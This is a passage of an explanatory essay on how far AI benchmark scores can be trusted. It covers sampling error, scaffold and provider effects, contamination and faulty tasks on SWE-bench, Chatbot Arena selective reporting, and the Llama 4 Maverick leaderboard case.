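- 52.9% at least once in five attempts;
- 15.5% in all five attempts.

If the model had the same 34.4% chance of solving each task, it would solve 88% of tasks at least once in five attempts and fewer than 1% all five times. The real figures are much closer together because the model solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

The "at least once" figure is useful to someone who can easily recognise a right answer, such as a programmer with good automatic checks. Someone who won't check the work should care more about the tasks that the model solves every time. Comparing one kind of figure with another can mislead. The tasks on SRE-Bench involve working out what a program does without seeing its source code. According to OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solves 88.0% of them in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while the older GPT-5.6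 Sol solves 55.9% and 68.7%. Astra's lead is about 31 or 32 points when both models get the same number of attempts, but 43 points if someone compares its four-attempt score with Sol's single-attempt score.

Many models also have a setting for how much they reason before answering. OpenAI's launch table gives the highest score each model reached at any reasoning effort, so people who use a lower setting may get worse results. Limits on the length of a task also affect scores. On a test of exploiting recent security flaws in the Chrome browser, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% with a limit of 300 turns. OpenAI says the model scored 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits.

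### Providers and computers

Evaluators usually access models over the internet, and several companies may offer the same open model. Epoch AI tested some of these models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, averaging four runs for each. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with some providers and below 40% with others.

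GLM-4.6 scored lower on science questions when a different company ran it, though the model was the same. Some providers rejected requests that came too quickly, and others sent back empty or incomplete answers. In tests of gpt-oss, the reasoning-effort setting never reached one provider, so the model scored the same at all three levels.

Epoch retried each failed request up to three times and marked it wrong if it still failed, because it wanted to measure how much the providers differed. It normally makes sure that no such errors remain in the scores on its own website. The 40-point gap therefore shows what a careless test can produce, but published scores are unlikely to contain many errors that large. The problems were worse for newer models, though, which evaluators are in a hurry to test.

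Even the software that sends requests to a model can change its score. On tau-bench, a test in which a second model plays the user, the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one.

When a model has to write and run programs, the evaluator has to give it a computer to work on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of programming tasks, each with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic tested the same Claude model and scaffold at six levels of resources, from a strict limit, where the system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, to no limit at all.

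| | Recommended amount | Three times as much | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that failed because of the system | 5.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Change in score | | About +2 points | +6 points |

The gain of about two points could easily be chance (p = 0.40), and Anthropic says that most of the tasks that crashed at the strictest level would have failed anyway. The score rose by almost another 4 points between three times the recommended amount and no limit, while system failures fell by only 1.6 points. Fewer crashes can't account for all of that rise, so the extra resources must have let the model solve tasks in ways that were impossible before.

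One task, fitting a statistical model, shows how this can happen. Some AI models begin by installing a large collection of standard data-analysis packages. Under a tight memory limit, the computer runs out of memory before they have written any code of their own. Other models write the mathematics from scratch, which needs much less memory. The memory limit can therefore favour one model over another even when both get the same computer.

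The six-point difference is between two extremes. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Giving the model five times as much memory there raised its score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, perhaps because of internet traffic, but did not measure this. It advises scepticism about leads below three points on tests of this kind unless the evaluator has documented and matched the set-ups.

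### GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its results table listed ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games that come without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the aim by playing. The score depends on how many moves the model needs compared with people. To get 100%, it has to finish every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

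The 99.9% score is genuine. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, ran the test itself with two different scaffolds. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features the developer built for its own model. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that they still fit in the context window.

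| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness, but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. Astra scores much higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. Its best adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

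OpenAI's table listed Astra's adapter score alongside the other models' scores from the Standard harness. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it had run Astra with two changed settings, but many people repeated the numbers without the footnote. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected TNW's own coverage and gave the fair comparison as 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol. Astra is still far ahead, but by 55 points instead of 92.

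Sol can also score much higher than 7.8%. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with the same two features. The official scaffold had been deleting Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, then raised Sol's score on the public games to 95.35%. Their scaffold has the model write the rules of each game as a program, test them against what happens and use the program to plan. They also reran any game on which Sol scored below 80 with more reasoning and kept the better result, which inflates the score. Still, Sol went from 13% to 95% on the same games without any change to the model.

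OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings that its customers get in ChatGPT and Codex. ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, The Decoder reports. Both positions make sense for different guesses. The adapter score is probably a better guide to what Astra can do in OpenAI's own products. A reader choosing between models needs scores from the same scaffold, or from the best scaffold available for each model. ARC Prize now plans to publish and label both scores.

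With the next generation of models, which one scores higher seems to depend on the scaffold. ARC Prize's *Results* list gives GPT-6.2 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 100% comes from a provider adapter, and that in the Standard harness Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%.

### Other differences in the same launch table

ARC-AGI-3 is the most extreme case in OpenAI's table, but the footnotes list several others. On the coding test FrontierCode, Astra had extra instructions about writing clean code. On a medical test, Claude Opus 5 answered the questions that Claude Fable 5.1 refused. On the security test ExploitGym, OpenAI removed a six-hour limit for its own two models. It says this made little difference because the models work quickly.

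Some scores also changed after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch post. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a very hard mathematics test, the score for Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%, and OpenAI now gives it as 87.8% again. The scores fit a test of only 41 questions, on which the drop from 87.8% to 78% is a difference of four right answers, from 36 to 32.

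OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation scores vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the scaffold and the run. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, said late changes are common because all of these are often still shifting in the days before a launch. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more suspicious and pointed out that a company can quickly rerun a test under different conditions to get a better score.

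### Sampling error

A score also depends on which questions happen to be on the test. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of correctly answering a question drawn at random from all the questions of a certain kind. Each question scores 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the average is *p*. A right answer is 1 − *p* above the average and a wrong one is *p* below it. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the average, is therefore

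p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The model's score is the average over *n* questions. If the results are independent, the variance of that average is *n* times smaller, and its square root is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 85% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 198) = 0.025, or 2.5 points. For 80% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, it is 1.8 points. The score will be within two standard errors of the model's underlying accuracy, *p*, about 95% of the time, so a score of 85% on GPQA Diamond is compatible with a *p* anywhere from about 80% to 90%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

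*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to do this kind of analysis for people who test language models. But the formula needs the number of questions, which developers don't always publish. Reuel and Hardy complained to Forlini that OpenAI had left out this number for the internal test on which Astra's hallucination rate is 4.2%. The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, but nearly half of the SWE-bench Verified tasks come from Django, and a model that is bad at Django will fail many of them together. The real error in predicting how a model will do on other projects is therefore probably larger than 1.8 points.

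### When one model leads by two points

Suppose model A scores 87% on GPQA Diamond and model B scores 85%. If they had answered separate sets of 198 questions, the standard error of A's lead would be

√(error of A² + error of B²) = √(2.4² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.5 points

Two equally good models would then differ by at least two points more than half the time. For scores of 82% and 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference is 2.5 points, and equally good models would differ by at least two points about 40% of the time.

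Two models being compared usually answer the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise. If a test happens to contain many hard questions, both models lose points, so the difference between them changes less. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) shows that models with similar overall scores tend to get the same questions right, so comparing them question by question can greatly reduce the noise.

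Only the questions on which the models differ affect the lead. If A alone is right on *b* questions and B alone is right on *c*, the lead is (b − c)/n, and

standard error of the lead = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

In each row below, A solves 410 of 500 tasks and B solves 400, so A leads by two points. The numbers are invented.

| Only A right | Only B right | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|
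| 82 | 72 | 2.5 points |
| 20 | 10 | 1.1 points |
| 13 | 3 | 0.8 points |

The top row is what we'd expect if the tasks A solves were unrelated to the tasks B solves, and A's lead there means very little. In the bottom row, the models agree on almost every task, so the same lead is good evidence that A is better at this kind of task. We can't tell which row applies from the two headline scores alone.

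The six models in OpenAI's launch table score between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a range of 3.4 points, or about seven questions. Calculated without question-by-question results, the standard error of that difference is 2.3 points, so the scores alone can't clearly separate even the highest-scoring model from the lowest.

### Running the same test again

A model can also give different answers when it takes the same test twice. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, the best and worst of ten runs with identical settings differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to 0 did not prevent this. Small rounding differences in the provider's computers can still change a word, and an early change can lead the model to a different approach. Pairs of runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text.

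A model's score on a single task is much less stable than its average over 500 tasks. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests models on professional work in real business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another, even though the software started in exactly the same state each time.

Averaging over many runs gets rid of this variation, but it doesn't remove the luck of which questions are on the test. The results for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym allow a rough estimate of both. With a score of 34.4% on 500 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points. The ten runs had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Variances add up, so the part that comes from the choice of tasks is about

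√(2.1² − 1.5²) ≈ 1.5 points

Averaging ten runs reduces the run-to-run error from 1.5 points to about 0.5, but the other source of error stays at 1.5. The total error therefore falls only from 2.1 points to 1.6, and a thousand more runs would barely reduce it further.

To predict the result of a rerun on the same 500 tasks, a reader only needs to allow for the run-to-run part. A prediction about new tasks of the same kind has to allow for both parts. Neither figure includes the effects of the scaffold or the computer, because those stay the same when someone repeats the test in one set-up.

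### How well published scores hold up

Despite all these ways for scores to differ, the eight published GPQA Diamond scores that Epoch AI checked were close to its own results. The full comparison is:

| Model | Published | Epoch | Difference | Epoch's standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
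| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 | 0.32 |

The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. None of the p-values here is close to that. Six of the eight published scores are higher than Epoch's, but that would happen fairly often by chance. The score for Mistral Large came from an outside evaluator, which Mistral endorsed. For the other seven models, the published scores are 1.1 points higher than Epoch's on average, with a standard error of about 1 point. That is consistent with no exaggeration, but also with a typical exaggeration of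 two or three points.

Epoch's method may also miss real differences between its scores and the developers' scores. Its standard errors are about as large as the sampling-error formula gives for 198 questions, so they seem to include the luck of which questions are on the test. Epoch and the developers used the same questions, so that luck should mostly cancel out when their scores are compared. On the other hand, the method treats each published score as exact, although the developers' results also vary from run to run.

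Even so, this is good evidence that these developers did not invent their GPQA Diamond scores. They could have raised the scores by having a model answer each question many times and submitting its most common answer, but Epoch found no sign of that either.

The result is much weaker evidence about other benchmarks. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and GPQA Diamond needs no tools and very little software. On coding and other agent tasks, an honest developer and an honest outside evaluator could easily get scores ten points apart because they chose different scaffolds. Even when their scores agree, a comparison between models isn't guaranteed to be fair. ARC Prize reproduced Astra's 99.9%, but comparing it with Sol's 7.8% was still misleading. If a model had been trained on the GPQA Diamond questions, its score would be just as inflated in Epoch's run as in the developer's.

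## Can a score rise without the skill rising?

A score can rise without any gain in skill when a model's training data contains test questions or answers, which is called contamination. A developer can also raise a score by training a model on material made to resemble the test, or by collecting many results and publishing only the best ones, which is called selective reporting. Faulty questions mostly lower scores, because a model can give a good answer and get no credit for it.

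The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, with its 500 bug-fixing tasks. It has suffered from both contamination and faulty tasks.

### Contamination

The bug reports in SWE-bench Verified and their human-written fixes are public. Brand and Denain point out that half of the reports date from 2020 or earlier, and that nobody updates the set. Any recent model was probably trained on the projects, their later versions and many of the reports, which can happen without any cheating.

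OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for contamination in models from three companies. OpenAI had GPT-5 question each model about every task. GPT-5 could see the task and the human fix, and had 15 turns to try different approaches. A judge model rated how much task-specific information came out, and in the strongest cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three models could reproduce some of the fixes:

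- GPT-5.2, given a task's ID and part of the bug report, wrote the exact condition that the fix had added to Django's login code.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that a fix had changed in an astronomy library, and quoted a programmer's comment word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, reproduced the fix to a check on usernames, including the line numbers.

OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks this worked on. It says that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but doesn't say how much more likely. The search therefore shows that contamination exists, but not how many points it adds.

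A model can benefit from remembering much less than a whole fix. In one Django task, the hidden checks require a new setting called edit_only, which the bug report doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had perhaps added edit_only around version 4.1 or 4.2, apparently recalling the release notes. That kind of knowledge also helps people who use Django, but it won't help with a company's private code.

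The effect on scores can be large. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a study of two older coding tests by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, which found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the questions most like their training data and those least like it. Some of that gap may exist because common kinds of question are also easier.

The effect can also be negligible. Anthropic investigated CharXiv, a test of reading charts from scientific papers, for the April 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview. (A system card is the developer's report on a model's tests, published with the model.) It found most of the question-and-answer pairs in the training data. Anthropic then altered 100 questions so that the answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest.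 Models relying on memorised answers should have scored lower on the altered questions, but Mythos Preview and two rival models all scored higher. The altered questions may have been slightly easier, which could hide a small effect, but a large one seems unlikely.

Anthropic couldn't do the same for MMMU-Pro, a test that uses images from textbooks and exams, because too few of its questions were easy to rewrite. It left that score out of the system card.

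### Faulty questions

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI published its audit in February 2026. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. Another team checked every flaw that an engineer reported.

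The reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. OpenAI says these flaws make a problem extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person.

| Flaw | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which demand details that the report doesn't mention | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check for more than the report asks for | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

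A task from the code-checking project Pylint has a narrow test. The task is to make a diagram-drawing tool take account of type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of data to expect. The human programmer who solved it happened to write a new function called get_annotation, and the hidden test imports a function of that name. A model that solves the problem without creating a function called get_annotation fails.

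One task from the mathematics library SymPy has a wide test, meaning one that checks for more than the task describes. The bug report mentions only a function that misses a solution to an equation. The human programmer fixed that bug and two others at the same time, and the hidden tests check all three fixes. Models often fixed the reported bug but failed the tests for the other two.

The audit implies a rough ceiling on scores. OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited, which is 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. If no model could solve any of those fairly, the highest fair score would be 418 out of 500, or about 84%. The top score at the time was 80.9%, so the best model would already have been solving 97% of the sound problems. This assumes that the 362 problems OpenAI didn't audit are all sound, and some may not be.

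Brand and Denain had estimated in June 2025 that only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty, which would put the ceiling between 90% and 95%. They examined 40 of the 85 problems that none of five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gave an estimate of about 6% for the whole benchmark. Also applying it to problems that only one or two of the systems had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

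The difference between 35% and 59% is too large to be explained by the choice of 40 problems. The two groups of reviewers probably had different standards. OpenAI had six or more people review each problem, which gave them more chances to notice a flaw. But Brand and Denain describe their assessment as intentionally strict, so it isn't obvious which estimate is more accurate.

Faulty tasks can make progress look slower than it is. Anthropic reports in its June 2026 system card that roughly a quarter of the 108 tasks in Toolathlon, a test of using office and business software, are impossible to pass as published. Six Claude models, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5, all score between 56.8% and 61.7%. If only about 75% of the tasks are possible, Mythos 5's 61.7% amounts to about 82% of them, and models have much less room to improve than the gap between 61.7% and 100%.

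### Scores above the ceiling

Models soon scored well above 84% on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic reported 93.9% for Mythos Preview two months after the audit. R&D World (2026) lists scores for three more Claude models, and Claude Opus 5 later reached 97.0% on the Vals AI leaderboard. Because only 418 problems have no known flaw, each of these models must have solved some of the 82 that do:

| Model | Score | Problems solved | Flawed problems solved, at least |
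|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 443 | 25 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | about 470 | about 52 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 475 | 57 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | about 478 | about 60 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 485 | 67 |

The last column is a minimum, because it assumes that the model solved every one of the other 418 problems.

One explanation is that the models remembered the fixes. OpenAI first suspected contamination in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. If *a* is the share of sound problems that a model solves and *r* is the share of flawed ones, then

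score = 0.836 × a + 0.164 × r

If one in six problems on a benchmark is flawed, two models that each solve 90% of the sound problems can still get different scores. A model that solves none of the flawed problems would score 75%, while one that solves 60% of them would score 85%. If the second model solved those flawed problems by recalling memorized answers, its ten-point lead would not reflect greater skill.

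But *r* doesn't have to come from memory. A careful programmer asked to fix one bug in the SymPy function might notice the other two and fix them as well, and a model that does this deserves the credit. Such thoroughness could explain success on the wide tests but would help less with the narrow ones. Even if Claude Opus 5 passed all 33 of the problems with wide tests or other flaws, it must have passed at least 34 of the 49 narrow ones. Some of those may require only a name or an error message that a model familiar with the project's conventions could guess. The audit may also have been too strict, and many of the 82 problems may have been fair. At the low end of Brand and Denain's estimate, only the last two scores in the table are above the ceiling, and not by much.

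Anthropic tested whether memorisation explained Mythos Preview's scores on three SWE-bench tests. It had a Claude model compare every attempted fix with the human one and estimate the probability that the fix was memorised. Signs of memorisation included copied comments, and identical code where other solutions were possible. Anthropic then removed every problem on which any model's attempt looked suspicious, and scored the rest. A strict filter removed 8% to 15% of the problems on each test and reduced Mythos Preview's lead over the older Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. Before filtering, the lead on SWE-bench Verified was 13.1 points.

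This is good evidence that Mythos Preview is a better programmer than Opus 4.6, but it doesn't show that the 93.9% score isn't inflated. Anthropic itself says the pattern is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder problems. The filter flags fixes that resemble the human one, so it could miss cases where a model has memorised a single required name and written the rest itself.

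Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published the totals without the label for each task, so outsiders can't identify the 82 problems and investigate them further. If they could, they might check how models name new functions. A model that names its function get_annotation without being told to has probably seen the fix.

### The replacement test

In the same announcement, OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Its search had found less contamination there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI withdrew the advice five months later, in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

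An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents that could run the code investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of all tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%).

Some of these faults raise scores, because an incomplete fix can pass when the hidden checks test too little of what the task asks for. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of all tasks, and the agent review did so for 4.1%. The remaining faults, which include overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions, tend to make good work fail. They affect 24.7% of tasks by the engineers' count and 23.3% by the agents' count, so the ceiling would be around 75% to 77%.

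The best published score was already 80.3%, so a leading model must again have passed at least 26 to 37 tasks that it supposedly couldn't pass fairly. Memorization may have helped here too. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI added a footnote about "evidence of memorization" to its SWE-Bench Pro score when it launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

Still, the best score on this test had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The faults are the same for every model, so they can't produce a 57-point rise by themselves. The models must have become much better either at these tasks or at remembering or guessing what the tests required. It would take a great deal of memorisation to account for most of the rise.

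### Training for the test

A developer can keep every test question out of the training data and still train on thousands of tasks that look just like them. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes a suspicion that developers do this for SWE-bench, with effects similar to memorisation. The paper presents this as something people assume, so it isn't strong evidence that developers do it.

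Better evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, LMArena's leaderboard, where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied how much of it came from the Arena. They then compared each version with another model on ArenaHard, a separate test with similar questions. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70% Arena data. The extra Arena data did little to improve results on other tasks.

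That gain reflects a real improvement, either at answering the kinds of questions Arena users ask or at giving the kinds of answers they like, and some customers want that. The gain becomes misleading when someone treats it as a sign that the model has improved at everything.

Companies have unequal access to this data. A company that runs its own model for the Arena receives the questions users send to that model, so companies with more models there collect more questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI received 19.2% and 20.4% of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) received 29.7% combined. Singh and colleagues don't show that any company trained on the data.

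### Publishing the best of many results

Suppose a developer has ten equally good versions of a model. Each version's score varies by chance around the same average, with a standard deviation of two points. The developer tests all ten and publishes the highest score.

The chance that all ten scores fall below some level is the chance that one score does, raised to the tenth power. It reaches 50% when the chance for one score is 93.3%, because 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5. In a normal distribution, 93.3% of results fall below a point 1.5 standard deviations above the average. So the best of ten is typically 1.5 × 2 = 3 points too high. On average, it is 1.54 standard deviations, or 3.1 points, too high.

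| Equally good versions tested | Average gain from publishing the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 27 | 4.0 points |

Most of the gain comes from the first few versions. If someone else reruns the highest-scoring version, the gain disappears on average, which makes this kind of inflation easier to detect than contamination.

In practice, the versions usually differ in quality, so some of the gain is real. If true quality also varied with a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten would score about 4.4 points above average, and half of that gain would remain on a rerun. Testing several versions and keeping the best is a normal way to develop a model, but it becomes a problem when the developer publishes the same score it used to choose the version.

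Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let some companies enter several versions of a model under code names and publish only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard and Google had ten. Meta released its Llama 4 models shortly afterward. The researchers found no private versions from academic labs.

To see how much luck could change a score, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both of which had seemed good enough to release, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

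A 17-point gap on this scale is small, since the higher-scoring model would win only about 52% of votes against the other. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so identical models could easily differ by 17 points. If those are the usual 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 10 points. Picking the best of 27 equally good versions would then add about 20 points by luck, which is enough to gain several places but not to turn a poor model into a leading one.

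The paper also reports a simulation of the gain, but its results are inconsistent, with about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. The simulated versions differed in true quality, so neither figure measures luck alone. The count of private versions and the trial with identical models don't depend on the simulation. Many of the researchers disclose that they worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

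Singh and colleagues asked the organisers to publish every score permanently, including scores for private versions, and to limit how many versions a company could test at once, perhaps to three. LMArena disputed the study, replying that a company isn't treated unfairly just because another chooses to submit more models, and that publishing scores for models the public can't use makes no sense. The second point is reasonable if the leaderboard collects fresh votes after the release, because luck in the private trial then matters less. But it doesn't address the extra data a company collects by testing more versions.

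### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score that put the model second on Chatbot Arena. The score came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. The version Meta released for download was different, and it later ranked outside the top thirty.

Meta said it experiments with many custom versions, and denied training on test sets. LMArena said Meta's interpretation of LMArena's policy didn't match what it expected from developers, and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. LMArena also said it had updated its rules to prevent similar confusion.

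This was more serious than publishing the best score from 27 equally good versions. That exaggerates the score a little, but the model people get is still as good as the others. Here the score came from a model that people couldn't get, so careful error bars wouldn't have helped them.

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit", and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Branford and Kraft quote the remark as an admission of manipulation. Switching models between tests inflates scores more than choosing one model for all of them. Suppose there are ten equally good versions and five tests, with the same two-point variation as before. Choosing the version with the best average adds about 1.4 points to that average, because good and bad luck partly cancel across the tests. Choosing the best version separately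 for each test adds 3.1 points to every score.

A developer can also choose which test results to publish. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5 included a score of 73.1% on an internal coding test, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI gave no results for other companies' models and no details of what the test contained. Readers can't tell if a company has twenty internal tests and publishes only its three best results, though that doesn't mean any particular company does so.

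### Separating progress from inflation

None of this means that rising scores are usually an illusion. Contamination often inflates the older model's score as well as the newer one's. When it does, it explains less of the difference between them, though it can still explain some if the newer model has memorized more of the test. Mythos Preview kept most of its lead over Opus 4.6 when Anthropic removed the suspicious problems, and Anthropic says the model also improved on internal tests that were in no training data.

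One way to check whether a score overstates a model's skill is to compare its gains on the suspect test with its gains on others. Using public data, *How good is Mythos?* finds Mythos Preview about three months ahead of the trend on SWE-Bench Pro, and a month or two ahead on many other good benchmarks. It warns of possible memorisation on SWE-Bench Pro. If memorisation explains the difference, it accounts for a month or two of the three-month lead, and the rest is real. But the difference could also arise because the model is unusually good at programming.

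The most direct check is to write new questions that are as hard as the old ones. A model should do about as well on the new questions unless it memorised the old answers. Anthropic's altered CharXiv questions are a small example. Some coding tests record when each problem appeared, so evaluators can use only problems published after a model's training data ends. Brand and Denain mention a model that did better on the newer problems in a version of SWE-bench with images, but there were few of those problems and they may have been easier.

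Fresh questions that are also harder don't settle much. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) replaced an earlier version of a coding test with new tasks from more projects:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
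| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 points |

The six models' scores were within 8 points of each other on the old version and span 22 points on the new one. Developers of the weaker models may have tuned them to the old test. But the human solutions in the new version change 89% more lines of code on average, and the grading is stricter, so the wider gap may instead reflect existing differences in skill that the old version didn't show. Cognition also sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in how people test coding agents.

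Private test sets are another safeguard, because developers can't train on questions they have never seen. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses code licensed from real companies. The best system, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, solved 38.8%, far below the roughly 95% that leading models get on SWE-bench Verified. These tasks are also much more complicated, which could explain the gap without contamination. The test has only ten tasks, so the choice of tasks could give the score a standard error of up to 15 points.

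A more informative check is whether newer models also improve on private tests. On AutomationBench, which tests office workflows with private questions, Anthropic reports 17.4% for Claude Fable 5 and 15.5% for the older Claude Opus 4.8. On the public SWE-Bench Pro, R&D World lists 80.0% and 69.2% for the same models. Fable 5's lead on both tests suggests some real progress. Its lead is much smaller on the private test, but the two tests cover such different work that this isn't good evidence of inflated scores on the public one.

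A private test is also only as trustworthy as the people who control it. The problems in FrontierMath, the hard mathematics test, were kept off the internet. But Branford and Kraft report that OpenAI had funded the test, that OpenAI and Epoch AI kept this secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model, and that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. They don't show that OpenAI broke the promise. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with a record of who checked the questions, what they removed and how they limited leaks, and would apply the same rule to companies' internal tests. Such a record matters more for private tests, because outsiders can't see the questions to look for faults.

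## How well does a score on one test predict results on another?

Benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together even when the tests look very different. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) compared benchmark scores with the "time horizon" used by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. They worked out the relationship from about 60% of the models and checked its predictions on the rest.

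R² measures how accurate the predictions are. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average every time. GPQA Diamond scores predicted time horizons with an R² of 0.75, although GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice science test and time horizons involve long programming jobs. Among the 18 benchmarks with enough data, the median R² was 0.62.

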